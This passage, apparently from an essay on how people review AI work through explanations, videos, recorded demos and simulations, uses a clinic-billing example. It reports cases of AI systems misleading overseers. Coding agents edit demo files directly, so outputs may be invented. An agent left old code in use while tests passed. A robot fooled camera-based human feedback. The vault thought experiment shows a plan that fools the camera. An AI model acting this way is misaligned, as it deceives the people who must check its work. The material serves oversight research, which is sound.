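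*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on five tasks about predicting a household's electricity use. The explanations did not improve accuracy and made it harder to spot predictions based on abnormal data. But the judges were language models standing in for people, so the result is at most a reason to run the same tests on human reviewers.

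These studies use the word "narrative" loosely. Lukassen and colleagues' explanations were lists of up to six bullet points, and Lane and colleagues' rationales gave reasons for a recommendation but did not necessarily recount any events. Neither of these experiments, nor Marusich and colleagues', compared a story with a plain list of the same reasons. They therefore support the claim that fluent reasons make people more compliant, but they are weaker evidence that stories in particular have this effect. The mock trial is much better evidence for the effect of story order itself, because everyone heard the same facts.

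### Checking a story at its joints

In a story, each event should lead to the next, and some of these links are easy to check. In Mr Lund's story, the manager can find his entry in the appointment book, look up the fee for 40 minutes and compare it with his bill. If she confirms six of the ten steps in the longer explanation, the chance that all ten are accurate rises from about 60% to about 81%.

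She can also test a stated cause by changing it. If the program charges the standard fee because the visit lasts 40 minutes, a test booking of 80 minutes should produce a different charge. If the charge stays the same, the explanation of the fee is wrong, even if the steps happened in the order given.

She can't check other parts of a story. For example, an AI system might write that it had thought carefully about late appointments and designed the program around patients' needs. The clinic's books would look the same if this were false. *How good is my story?* (2024) makes a similar distinction for stories based on SHAP. A second language model extracts the story's claims about the prediction so researchers can compare them with the original figures. But the story may also contain assumptions drawn from general knowledge, which the figures can't confirm. For instance, SHAP can show that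 a large loan counted against an applicant, but not that large loans put families under strain.

Even if each step in a story follows from the one before, the story may be about the wrong patient. Mr Lund came at 10 a.m., so his story can be entirely true even if the program charges twice after midnight. The manager should choose the patient herself and ask for a story about someone whose appointment runs past midnight. If the AI system replies that the program records one visit and adds one charge, but a test appointment produces two charges, she can tell a programmer that the program goes wrong between recording the visit and adding the charge.

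She also has to check what happens after the story ends. The program may add the first charge on Tuesday, as described, and the second on Wednesday. If the story stops on Tuesday night, every event in it is true, and she will find the fault only by checking the patient's account for Wednesday.

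## Explanatory videos and the feeling of understanding

The clinic manager can learn from a story what the billing program did with one appointment. An explanatory video can also teach her, for example, how software stores dates, so that she can better judge the program herself. Programmers with more knowledge fixed more of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, so a lesson that made reviewers more competent could help a great deal. But a lesson can also make people feel more competent than they are.

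There are good reasons to expect videos to teach. In *Helping Figures Tell their Story! Paper-Grounded Video Generation Explaining Complex Scientific Figures*, Mondal, Baghirov and Boyd-Graber (2026) cite research finding that people learn more from words and pictures together when the narration matches what is on the screen, when something draws their attention to the relevant part, and when the explanation comes in steps.

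### How a system makes a lesson

TheoremExplainAgent, which Ku, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *TheoremExplainAgent*, introduced, turns the name and a short description of a theorem into a narrated animation. It uses two AI agents, a planner and a coder, and works roughly like this:

1. The planner divides the explanation into scenes.
2. For each scene, it writes the narration and specifies the shapes, formulas and movements on the screen.
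3. The coder turns each scene into a Python program that uses Manim, a free library for mathematical animation.
4. A text-to-speech service reads the narration aloud.
5. The computer runs the programs to produce the video. If one stops with an error, the coder reads the error message and rewrites the program, up to five times.

The last step repairs only mistakes that stop a program from running. If the narration misstates the theorem or an arrow points the wrong way, the program still runs and the viewer gets a faulty lesson.

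Ku and colleagues tried the system on 240 theorems from mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science. It produced a complete video for 93.8% of them with OpenAI's o3-mini model and for 55% with GPT-4o. These figures count all finished videos, whether or not they were correct. Its videos lasted up to ten minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for those made by models without the planner and coder.

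Later systems include more checks. *Code2Video* (Chen, Lin and Shou, 2025) adds a critic, a model that watches the finished video and moves any overlapping text or pictures. *From Content Generation to Learning Support* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PIVOT, which also checks formulas and explanations for mistakes. PIVOT then quizzes the viewer and makes a second video about any question they get wrong.

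By February 2026, people were also using generated video overviews to try to keep up with code that AI agents had written. Their situation is close to the clinic manager's. A viewer can check a video about a well-known theorem against a textbook, but no textbook covers a program that an agent has just written. If the video is based on the agent's description, it may show the intended program rather than the actual one.

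Mondal and colleagues' system, MINARD, avoids part of this problem. It explains a diagram from a scientific paper by highlighting only parts it has found in the original, so the viewer sees the diagram itself instead of a new drawing. A video about the billing program could similarly show real entries from the appointment book and real bills. The narration could still be wrong, but the manager could compare it with those records.

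### What the ratings measure

Ku and colleagues had AI models score each video on the accuracy and depth of the narration, its logical flow, the relevance of the pictures, their layout and the consistency of the visual style. The o3-mini videos and ten human-made YouTube videos both averaged 0.77 out of 1.

To check these automatic scores, the researchers asked 12 science and engineering students to rate 40 of the videos. On a scale where 1 means that the two sets of ratings put the videos in the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 0.72 for the relevance of the pictures but only 0.14 for accuracy and depth. A high automatic score for accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that a person would find the explanation accurate, let alone that it is accurate. The researchers did not test whether anyone learned a theorem from the videos.

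Ku and colleagues did find a possible advantage of video for reviewers. In one example, a model had misunderstood chain coding, a way of recording the outline of a shape as a series of directions. Its written explanation showed that the answer was wrong but not why. In the video, misplaced arrows revealed how the model had misread the directions. An animation has to show exactly where each arrow goes, which a written explanation can leave vague. This is a real advantage, but the researchers already knew that the answer in this one example was wrong. A reviewer would have to notice the misplaced arrows without knowing that. Ku and colleagues warn that undetected errors could give viewers "false confidence".

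Ma and colleagues' study of PIVOT relied on the opinions of 32 instructors. The instructors watched a lesson and read a quiz question. They then saw a plausible wrong answer, shown as if a student had given it, followed by a video correcting the mistake. All but one said this sequence would teach better than a video alone.

No students took part, though the instructors' opinions are some evidence because teachers know what confuses students. The instructors had to say whether the method "improves my learning efficiency", although they teach this kind of material. TheoremExplainAgent, the comparison system, provided only a video, so the instructors may have preferred PIVOT for its quiz and correction rather than for better videos. Ratings improved most in physics, which had only three instructors.

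Mondal and colleagues asked PhD students to rank videos by how well they explained a diagram. The students' top choice 74% of the time was narration based on both the diagram and its paper, rather than narration based on the diagram alone or a summary. The rankings measured which explanation the students preferred, but the students were not tested on whether they understood the diagram.

### Two kinds of quiz

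Chen and colleagues did test learning, in two ways. The first used an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the student. The researchers instructed it to behave as though it knew nothing about a topic, then showed it a video and measured how much its quiz score rose. The instruction doesn't remove information already in the model, so a video might only need to prompt answers the model could already give, whereas a person new to the topic would have to learn them from the video.

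The second test used 40 volunteers, most of them middle-school pupils, in five groups of eight. Each group watched one kind of video on 20 topics and answered five questions per topic. The group that watched Code2Video's best videos, which averaged two minutes, scored 80%. The group that watched professional videos, which averaged 17 minutes, scored 79%, although many of them did not watch to the end. Another group scored 8% after watching eight-second clips from Veo 3, a Google model that generates video directly. The text in these clips was often garbled.

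No group took the quiz without a video, but the eight-second clips can't have taught much, so the scores of the people who watched them roughly show how people would do without a lesson. The difference between 8% and 80% is good evidence that a generated video can teach people facts about a topic. With eight people in each group, the one-point difference between the generated and professional videos is too small to show that either taught better.

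The volunteers answered questions about what the videos had taught. They didn't judge whether machine work was right, and none of the videos explained a wrong answer convincingly.

### Darts, dancing and landing a plane

Psychologists have compared what people think they have learned from a video with what they can do afterwards. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, ran six experiments with 2,225 people. In three of them, people watched a three- to eight-second clip of someone performing a skill. Some watched it once and others 20 times. The table compares the results people predicted for themselves with those they achieved.

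| Skill | Prediction after 1 viewing | Prediction after 20 | Result after 1 viewing | Result after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing one dart (points out of 100) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalking (rating out of 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a hidden path with reversed controls (% match) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

In all three experiments, extra viewings raised people's predictions but did not detectably improve their performance. In the darts experiment, some people made the predictions and others threw the darts. In the other two, the same people did both, and knew when predicting that they would have to try the skill.

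In another experiment, people judged whether they could pull a tablecloth from under a set of dishes. Those who saw the trick 20 times were more confident than those who saw it once (3.9 against 3.1 on a seven-point scale). Extra time alone was not enough to produce this effect, since reading instructions for a minute instead of five seconds made no detectable difference. Repeated watching also had no detectable effect when the researchers cropped the video to show the table but not the performer's movements. So the extra confidence seems to come from being able to follow the steps, which explanatory videos are meant to help people do.

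Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022), in *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, asked 780 people to imagine that they were on a small plane and had to land it because the pilot was incapacitated. About half first watched a silent video of a landing, which lasted nearly four minutes and didn't show what the pilots' hands were doing. A retired pilot who had trained others called the video "100% useless".

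In the first experiment, people who had watched the video rated their confidence that they could land a plane without dying at 38 out of 100, compared with 29 for those who hadn't. Both groups said that landing a plane takes a great deal of expertise, but they seem not to have applied this to themselves.

The second, larger experiment found a smaller difference in confidence, 34 with the video against 29 without it, and the size of the difference depended on the order of the questions. The video raised confidence by ten points when the researchers first asked people about landing without dying, but by less than one point when they first asked whether people could land as well as a pilot. Jordan and colleagues had not expected this result and treat it as exploratory. It suggests that the video's effect is fragile and that thinking about a demanding standard first may prevent it.

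### A minute with the juggling pins

In Kardas and O'Brien's last experiment, 145 museum visitors watched a juggler 20 times and rated how much they had learned. Each then spent a minute writing a step-by-step explanation of what the juggler had done, reading the size and weight of the pins, or holding the pins without being allowed to juggle them.

Briefly holding the pins was the only thing that detectably changed how much people thought they had learned. The average rating of those who held them fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale, while the average for those who wrote an explanation stayed at 2.7. Nobody went on to juggle, so the experiment shows that holding the pins made people less confident, but not that it made their confidence more accurate. Few of them had ever tried juggling pins, though, so the lower ratings were probably closer to the truth.

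The clinic manager might do a similar exercise by pausing the video, working out the bill for an appointment that runs past midnight, and then running that appointment through the program. Unlike holding the pins, this might also reveal the fault. But nobody in the experiment was checking anything, so it doesn't show how much such an exercise would help a reviewer.

### When science sounds easy

An explanation that is easy to understand can also make people feel qualified to judge it. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which non-experts read arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or in familiar words. After reading the easier versions, people agreed with the claims more, felt more confident in their own judgement and were less interested in consulting an expert. Psychologists call this the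 *easiness effect*.

Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports a similar result from a paper by Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and two colleagues at the University of Münster, who compared articles for the general public with articles for experts. The researchers suggest that a simplified account can leave readers thinking they already have a fairly complete picture.

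The effect also appears with video. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* tested animated summaries of psychology studies. According to tutor2u, an education website, the researchers randomly assigned 179 students who weren't studying psychology to watch summaries in either everyday or academic language. The University of Cologne, where the researchers work, says that people understood the simpler videos better, found them more credible and felt more able to evaluate the studies themselves.

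The students had some reason to be more confident, since they had understood more. But a person can know what a study claims without being able to tell whether its methods support the claim. Similarly, a clear video might teach the manager exactly how the program is supposed to charge for appointments without showing her whether the code does so.

If the same thing happens to reviewers, the reduced interest in experts may be the most harmful effect. A reviewer who can't judge an output can still send it to someone who can. If a video persuades her that she no longer needs to, she may miss more faults than she would have without it, even if she learned something from it.

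### Does this apply to reviewers?

These experiments mostly measured what people thought they could do or felt qualified to judge. No participants had to accept or reject a machine's output, so applying the results to the review of machine work is an inference.

One objection to that inference is that reviewers don't have to perform the skill. Leike's football spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play. Someone who wrongly believes she can moonwalk may still recognise a bad moonwalk, and watching a good one 20 times might help her do so.

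However, checking is also a skill. If the manager watches someone trace a bill through the program and find a mistake, she may believe she could do the same with any bill, though she has never tried. The inference seems strongest for videos that demonstrate how to check.

The clips were also much less informative than a good lesson. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people might judge their abilities more accurately if the pilot explained each action and its purpose, or if the landing were difficult. Kardas and O'Brien suggest showing videos of performers who are unskilled or still learning. Generated lessons usually present a smooth explanation that reaches the right answer, so including a reviewer's failed attempts might give viewers a better idea of how hard checking is.

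### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Teaching can succeed even when the machine is better than any human at the task. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They first looked for patterns in the program's internal calculations that seemed to guide its moves. They kept only those that were new compared with human games and that another AI system could learn from examples.

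Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in them, and tried new positions that involved the same ideas. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set.

The researchers measured how the players played in positions they hadn't studied, so the result doesn't depend on whether the players felt they had learned something. It is still weak evidence that the lessons caused the improvement, because there were only four players and no comparison group that practised without the lessons. Grandmasters also have much more relevant knowledge than most reviewers, and the lessons were examples rather than videos.

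The measure of success would also need to change for reviewers. AlphaZero plays so well that agreeing with it more often is a reasonable sign of better chess. But a reviewer who learned to agree with the billing agent more often might be accepting more faulty programs.

### A fair trial

In a fair trial, researchers would give reviewers a mix of sound and faulty outputs and randomly decide who gets a video. The same system should make all the videos in the same way, because reviewers at work won't get special videos for faulty outputs. The researchers would then compare the acceptance rates for sound and faulty outputs, and d′, with and without the video.

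The researchers would need at least two other comparison groups. One would read the narration as text, to show whether the pictures and animation add anything. Another would watch an unrelated video of the same length, to show whether any video would have the same effect. The researchers should also ask reviewers how confident they are and whether they want a specialist to look at the output. If confidence rises while d′ stays the same, the video has made reviewers more confident without improving their ability to tell good output from bad.

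The trial should test two kinds of lesson separately. A general lesson on how software handles dates can't repeat the program's mistakes, because it isn't based on that program, and it might prompt the manager to ask about midnight. A video about the program itself could save her more work, but it might repeat the agent's misunderstanding or leave out the case that goes wrong. The researchers could test whether either lesson had lasting benefits by giving people new programs a week later without any video.

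Such a trial would need far more people than the eight per group in Chen and colleagues' study. Suppose people accept half of the faulty programs without a video and 40% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would have to judge about 385 faulty programs. If each person judged four faulty programs and four sound ones, each group would need nearly 100 people, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

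TheoremExplainAgent, Code2Video, PIVOT and MINARD did not include a trial of this kind. Chen and colleagues' quiz came closest because it tested what viewers had learned, but viewers didn't have to find mistakes. Adding wrong outputs, with videos that explain them as if they were right, would be a fairly simple next step.

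## Recordings of what a machine did and films of what it would do

An explanatory video teaches the clinic manager something she can apply to many cases. A recording of the billing program turning a booking into a bill gives her evidence that it did so at least once, even if she has no idea how. A film of a simulated night with three late appointments is a prediction of what the program would do.

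One video can combine all of these. If a narrator says "the program charges once for every visit" over footage of a single visit, the footage supports the claim for that visit but not for the others. The manager only needs to know that the footage is genuine to believe the claim about that visit, but she needs some reason to trust the simulation before she believes a prediction.

### Agents that record their own work

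The programmer Simon Willison does not trust a new feature until he has seen it running, however many automated tests it passes. *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built* (Willison, 2026) presents two tools that let a coding agent show him its work. With Showboat, the agent builds a document piece by piece, adding notes and pictures or running commands. Showboat copies each command and its output into the document. Rodney lets the agent operate a web browser and take screenshots.

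The outputs and screenshots are evidence of what the software did. The notes are only the agent's description of that evidence, so a reviewer should check that each output supports the note above it.

Willison wanted to leave agents few opportunities to cheat, but he has seen them do it. The document is an ordinary text file, and an agent sometimes edits it directly instead of using Showboat, so the file could contain outputs that no command produced. Showboat can also rerun every command and check whether anything has changed, though Willison isn't entirely convinced by the design of this feature. Rerunning a command should expose an invented output if the command gives the same result every time. It can't expose a badly chosen command, because that will give the same uninformative result again.

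In June 2026 he released a tool that makes videos, which he described in *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video*, published under his username, simonw (2026). The tool follows a script, called a storyboard, that lists the pages to open, the buttons to click and the text to type. In his example, he asked an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to record the new features of a database program. The agent wrote the whole storyboard, so it chose both the scenes and the data shown in them.

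The video shows someone adding three rows to a table and then creating a new table from three more. All six rows are tidy and complete, so a viewer learns that the features work on data like that, but not what happens if a column is missing or somebody pastes in the wrong file. The script also replaces the browser's clipboard with a stand-in, so when "Copied" appears, the text has gone to the stand-in and not to the clipboard a user would paste from. This is probably a practical workaround, but nobody could tell from the video.

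A storyboard can change much more than the clipboard. An example in shot-scraper's documentation, *Recording videos*, changes the text of a page's main heading during the recording. The same instruction could make two charges on a bill look like one. A reviewer should therefore ask for the storyboard too. It is much shorter than the program, and most of its steps are instructions such as "click" and "pause". Even the clinic manager could see which scenes the agent had chosen, though she might need help with any step that runs code.

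Companies have built similar features into their products. Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings* describes agents that operate a program on a desktop separate from the user's computer, record it on video and attach the video to the proposed change. Warp's software labels clicks and key presses and cuts the periods when the agent was thinking or waiting. The cuts save the reviewer time, but they also remove delays while the program waits for a network, so a slow program may look fast.

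Warp calls these videos "concrete proof" and considers reproducing a bug one of their strongest uses, because the video either shows the bug or doesn't. A genuine video of a bug proves that the bug exists, but a video without the bug proves much less, because the agent may not have created the conditions that cause it.

Recordings are most useful for checking work that looks finished but isn't. In the Redwood researcher's example, Claude wrote new versions of a program's functions but left the program using the old ones, and the tests still passed. The change was meant to make the program interruptible, so a recording of somebody trying to interrupt it would probably have exposed the fault. Neither Willison nor Warp reports how many faults reviewers catch or miss when they use recordings.

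### One booking at ten in the morning

Suppose the clinic manager asks her agent for a video showing that the billing program works. In the video, the agent books Mr Lund for 10 a.m., opens his account and shows a single charge. The video is unedited and the charge is correct. The manager now knows that the program can read a booking, find a price and produce a bill, which rules out many possible faults, but she still doesn't know whether it correctly bills appointments that run past midnight.

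More videos of the same kind wouldn't help. If the agent always picks a typical daytime booking, even a hundred videos won't include a late one, though a large enough random sample of appointments probably would. The agent can do this without trying to hide anything. People naturally pick an ordinary example to show that something works, and an agent that had thought of the midnight problem would probably have fixed it.

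The manager can improve the video by choosing the scenes herself. One of Warp's sample requests, for a feature that gives groups of tabs different colours, lists the scenes the agent should show: the feature switched off, the feature switched on, and groups being added until the colours run out and start again. The video covers this last, unusual case because the person who wrote the request thought of it.

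Her own request could be just as short: "Book a visit from 11.40 p.m. on Tuesday to 12.20 a.m. on Wednesday. Show me every charge on the account for both days." She needs the second sentence because a video that stopped on Tuesday would show only one charge. Writing this request takes no programming knowledge, but she has to think of testing a visit that runs past midnight. In the Python experiment, most reviewers who missed a silent defect had not thought of the right test.

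### The hand in front of the camera

One result from a 2017 study shows how a genuine recording can mislead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's judgements of video clips, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person watched two clips at a time, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one.

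The reward model gives a score to each moment in a clip and adds the scores up. If the totals for clips A and B are R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is:

P(A preferred) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made.

Checking by video worked well here. People needed only three to five seconds to answer an average question, and they didn't have to be experts. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. Most people can recognise a backflip even though they can't do one or describe one in mathematics.

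It went wrong when the task was to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The video accurately showed the scene from that camera, but a flat picture doesn't show how far the hand is from the object. People approved of what looked like a grasp, so the reward model learned to score it highly and the robot learned to do it.

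OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. More comparisons without the lines would not have helped, because people would have kept approving the same illusion. The robot tried many movements, and the training strengthened the ones that looked right on camera, so it could deceive people without intending to.

Training coding agents on reviewers' approval of their demonstrations could have a similar effect. The clinic's agent might polish the screen shown in the video but never learn about the second charge, because no reviewer saw it.

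### Which moments to show

People can't watch everything a machine does, so they need a selection of clips. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, chooses clips automatically for agents trained by trial and error. Such an agent estimates how well things will go after each action it could take. HIGHLIGHTS picks the moments when these estimates differ most, because the choice of action seems to matter most then.

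In the video game Pacman, for instance, an agent near a ghost might give one direction a value of 10 and the other −50. The difference of 60 would make this moment a highlight. In an empty corridor, the values might be 10 and 9, and HIGHLIGHTS would skip the moment. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) reports that people who watched such clips could tell which of three Pacman agents played better, and were more accurate than people who saw clips chosen in simpler ways.

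However, HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own estimates to measure how important a moment is. If those estimates wrongly rate a dangerous situation as ordinary, HIGHLIGHTS will probably leave it out. A similar system for the billing program would have no basis for picking midnight, because the program treats a late appointment as two ordinary entries.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested 11 ways of choosing clips, using the video game Frogger, in which a player guides a frog across a busy road and then a river. They trained three agents. One played best. Another could see cars from further away, so it crossed cautiously and was hit less often. The third had learned to avoid the water, so it never got across the river.

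They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77, after removing those who had rushed or failed a quiz about the rules. Each person saw six sets of clips. Each set was chosen in a different way and showed all three agents side by side. Most sets had four clips per agent, each about five seconds long. Participants believed they were watching human players. They judged which players could reach advanced levels, which needed help, where in the game each spent its time and where each needed practice.

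The table shows how far participants' comparison of the three agents was from the agents' real performance in 2,000 games. A score of 0 means the two matched, and 1 means they were as different as possible.

| Clips shown | Who can reach advanced levels | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable situations | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Unfavourable situations | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
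| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Favourable and unfavourable | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Common and rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One run from a bad situation to a good one | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People shown common situations judged accurately how far each agent could get, but were very poor at judging which agents needed help. Rare situations had the opposite effect. People shown a mixture did well on both. This is encouraging for reviewers, because a developer can choose a mixture by counting how often situations occur, without knowing which contain faults. For the clinic, a system could sort last month's appointments by time of day and pick a few at 10 a.m. and a few near midnight.

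The set with one clip of each kind did badly, so variety alone wasn't enough. The researchers suspect the set confused people. Half of its clips also showed rare or uncertain situations, which may have made the agents look worse than they were.

The paper concludes that showing only good or only bad moments can mislead people. The table supports this more clearly for bad moments than for good ones. Clips of good moments misled people mainly about where the agents spent their time, with scores of 0.70 and 0.60 for two of the three agents. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and only about 42 people saw each set, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

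No set of clips accurately showed people where the agent that feared water needed practice. Scores on that question ranged from 0.44 to 0.80. People tended to think it needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was jumping onto the logs in the river. The scoring may partly explain the poor results, because the researchers counted the places where an agent died as the places where it needed practice. This agent stayed out of the water and usually died when a car hit it, so correctly answering "the river" would have made the score worse.

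People who saw a misleading selection of clips were about as confident as those who saw a good one, and the differences in confidence between selections were not significant by the researchers' standard. A reviewer therefore can't rely on her own doubts to detect a poor selection. Similarly, the experiments with darts and moonwalking found that watching can raise confidence without improving ability.

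A written summary can cover far more events than a video. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 attempts by each agent at small puzzles, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. They turned the records into text and had a language model describe how the agent behaved. They compared these descriptions with HIGHLIGHTS videos in a study of 192 people.

After watching two minutes of an agent's full attempts, participants read a written summary and watched a video summary. The written summary scored higher on every rating, and 75.5% of people thought it was better for understanding the agent. In a second task, each person got only one kind of summary and had to work out which of three short videos showed the agent it described. People did better than chance with both kinds, but accuracy didn't differ detectably between them for any of the three agents (p = .31, .41 and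 .39). For one agent, people who read the text were still significantly more confident.

Some participants liked the text summaries because they explained why an agent did something. One participant, who had been puzzled when an agent turned at apparently random corners, said the summary gave the reason. But the language model had only a record of what the agent saw and did, so any reason it gave was a guess. Six graduate students who work with such agents scored the summaries' main points at an average of 0.82 out of 1, with half marks for partly correct points. None accepted the statement that one agent frequently checked the neighbouring squares for walls.

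Admoni and colleagues suggest pairing each pattern described in the text with a clip of it. A reviewer could then check that the pattern occurred at least once. She would still have to ask how often it occurred and whether the agent sometimes did the opposite.

### Watching a plan before anyone carries it out

The midnight fault is easy to test, because the manager can make a false booking and delete it afterwards. Nobody can try out a new dam or a national health policy that way. A person could instead look at a simulation of what the plan would do and approve it only if she liked the result.

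In discussions of AI safety, this idea goes back at least to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "Tool AI", which would work out options and present them to people instead of acting by itself. In a forum note on the debate, a writer who signs as Eli sketched what such a system might look like. Eli wrote the note for personal use and called the proposal a "bold posit", so it is only a starting point.

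The user makes a request in ordinary language, such as "cure cancer without harming the biosphere", and the system asks about anything unclear. A simulator then produces hundreds or even millions of plans that achieve the goal, and a model of the user ranks them by how much she would like them. She can watch the highest-ranked ones unfold over days or decades in an "immersive" viewer, which also highlights the consequences most likely to upset her.

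If she doesn't understand something, the viewer explains it in very simple terms, then explains anything in that explanation she doesn't understand. Eli expects these *recursive explanations* to grow into textbooks on whole fields that the AI invented to solve the problem.

Recursive explanations could make each step easy, but there may be far too many steps. Suppose an explanation contains five unfamiliar ideas, and the explanation of each idea contains five more. After four levels, the user has 780 further explanations to read, which would take 65 hours for one plan at five minutes each. She would also be learning a new field from the system whose plan she has to judge, with no other source to compare it with.

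Eli recognizes that the proposal offers many opportunities for deception and could fail completely if the AI were working against the user. If the model of the user lacks one of her values, a plan that violates this value could also rank highly, and the viewer wouldn't warn her. Eli suggests that large teams could spend a long time exploring the simulations, and that people might prefer plans they can reverse.

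The first draft of the note almost ranked plans by how likely the user was to *approve* them. Eli changed this to how much she would *like* them, because ranking by approval would reward plans that deceived her. The distinction is hard to build into a system because approval is much easier to observe.

Choosing from so many plans makes the problem worse. Suppose that 100 of a million plans cause serious harm but look perfect in the viewer, and that every other plan has some visible drawback. A user who picked a plan at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful one, but a user who picked the plan that looked best would get a harmful one every time.

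### The diamond in the vault

A bad plan could look perfect because the simulation is wrong about the future, or even when the simulation is completely accurate. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) explains the second case with the example of a vault that protects a diamond.

An AI system controls the vault's doors and other machinery, and a camera shows the diamond. The system is good at predicting what the camera will show after any series of actions. People don't understand the machinery, so they watch the predicted video for each plan and choose a plan whose video shows the diamond still in place at the end.

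Suppose one plan lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video correctly shows what the camera will record, but that looks like a diamond in the vault, so people approve the plan and lose the diamond.

The robot hand had similarly looked successful on camera without doing what people wanted. But someone could look at the simulated scene and see that the hand was empty, whereas people rely on the vault's camera because they have no better way to find out what would happen.

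A clinic could have the same problem with a more ordinary system. Suppose a patient complains about a double charge and the manager asks for a fix. She judges each proposed fix by a simulated view of the accounts screen. One fix corrects the calculation, while another only hides the second charge on the screen. Both simulations accurately predict that the screen will show one charge for each visit. The difference appears only on the bills that patients receive.

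### Adding more cameras

The obvious remedy is to look from more angles. A second camera might show the thief or the edge of the picture, just as OpenAI's white lines showed the gap between the hand and the object. The clinic's manager could ask to see the printed bills as well as the accounts screen.

Extra cameras help a great deal if nothing is searching for a way around them. A system that searches through many plans may find one that fools them all. Suppose that one plan in a thousand fools any given camera, and that fooling one camera makes it no easier to fool another. Then one plan in a million fools two cameras, and one in a billion fools three. A search through a billion plans would still find about a thousand that fool two cameras and about one that fools three.

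In practice, fooling one camera often makes it easier to fool the next, for example when both send their pictures through the same computer. One camera that the system can't tamper with is therefore more useful than several that it can. Similarly, the bank's record of what patients paid is better evidence than another screen in the billing program, because the agent can't change the bank's record.

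Even this works better for recordings than for predictions. The manager can get real records from the bank after the program has run, but before then she can see only the simulator's prediction of them. If a mistake can be undone, she could run the program for one night, hold the bills, and compare the real results with the prediction. This is partly why Eli's preference for reversible plans makes sense.

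### Putting questions to the model

Another reply is to ask the system what the camera can't show. To predict the video correctly, the system may need to work out that the thief will take the diamond. If so, it has the information people want, and they only need it to answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?" honestly.

Asking a model about its work sometimes helps. When the Redwood researcher asked one whether a method it had combined with others was cheating, he got the answer immediately. But he could check the answer, and people most need to ask when they can't.

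Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined how developers might train a system to answer such questions. Developers could start with cases in which people know what happened to the diamond, and reward correct answers. But the system could learn either to report what it has worked out about the diamond or to report what a person would believe after watching the video. Both earn the same reward in the training cases, where people know the truth, but they give different answers when the video deceives people.

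More training cases of the same kind wouldn't separate the two. If people answered some of the training questions wrongly, the second way would score higher, because it would repeat their mistakes. A perfect score on checkable questions therefore doesn't prove that a trained system will be honest about the others, though this doesn't show that it would answer dishonestly.

Researchers can avoid this problem in simple settings by calculating the answers from a record of what the machine did. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) did this for teams of simulated robots in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method repeatedly records what each robot does in each kind of situation. A user can then ask when a robot does something, why it didn't do something, or what it does under certain conditions. In a search-and-rescue task, for example, the user might ask why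 two ground robots aren't removing an obstacle. The program compares that situation with those in which they do remove obstacles and describes the difference.

In their user study, these explanations significantly improved people's answers to questions about the robots' behaviour. Because the method derives its answers from observed behaviour, it cannot tailor them to please people. But it can use only features listed beforehand, such as whether a robot has detected a fire. If nobody listed "runs past midnight" as a feature of an appointment, no answer about the billing program could include it. The method also summarises the robots' most probable course of action, so it would leave out something that happens once in a thousand appointments.

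### Asking what the film leaves out

A reviewer can also ask what the agent did or decided that doesn't appear in the video. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, studied how well AI monitors can find such decisions. In one experiment, they changed working programs so that the programs broke the written requirements but still passed all the existing tests. One program was supposed to count only exact matches with the right answer, but the changed version also accepted answers with a similar meaning. A video of that program would show it running and producing a score, but wouldn't show that the score included inexact matches.

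Another test used 100 real sessions of people working with coding agents. The monitor saw each session up to the point where the user objected to something, and had to identify the decision the user would want to check. One such decision was to delete saved data while tidying up at the end of a session.

Sun and colleagues also built a tool that groups the evidence of what an agent did and links each group to its source. It helped the monitors in most comparisons across eight models, but they still missed a lot. On the real sessions, the best score on any of the three measures was 0.61 out of 1. The main experiments scored the monitors, not human reviewers, so they don't show how many more faults people would catch with a monitor's help.

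A monitor of this kind might report to the clinic manager that the program splits appointments by date, and that nobody asked it to. She could judge that decision at once, because she knows that one visit should mean one charge. She wouldn't have to think of appointments that run past midnight herself.

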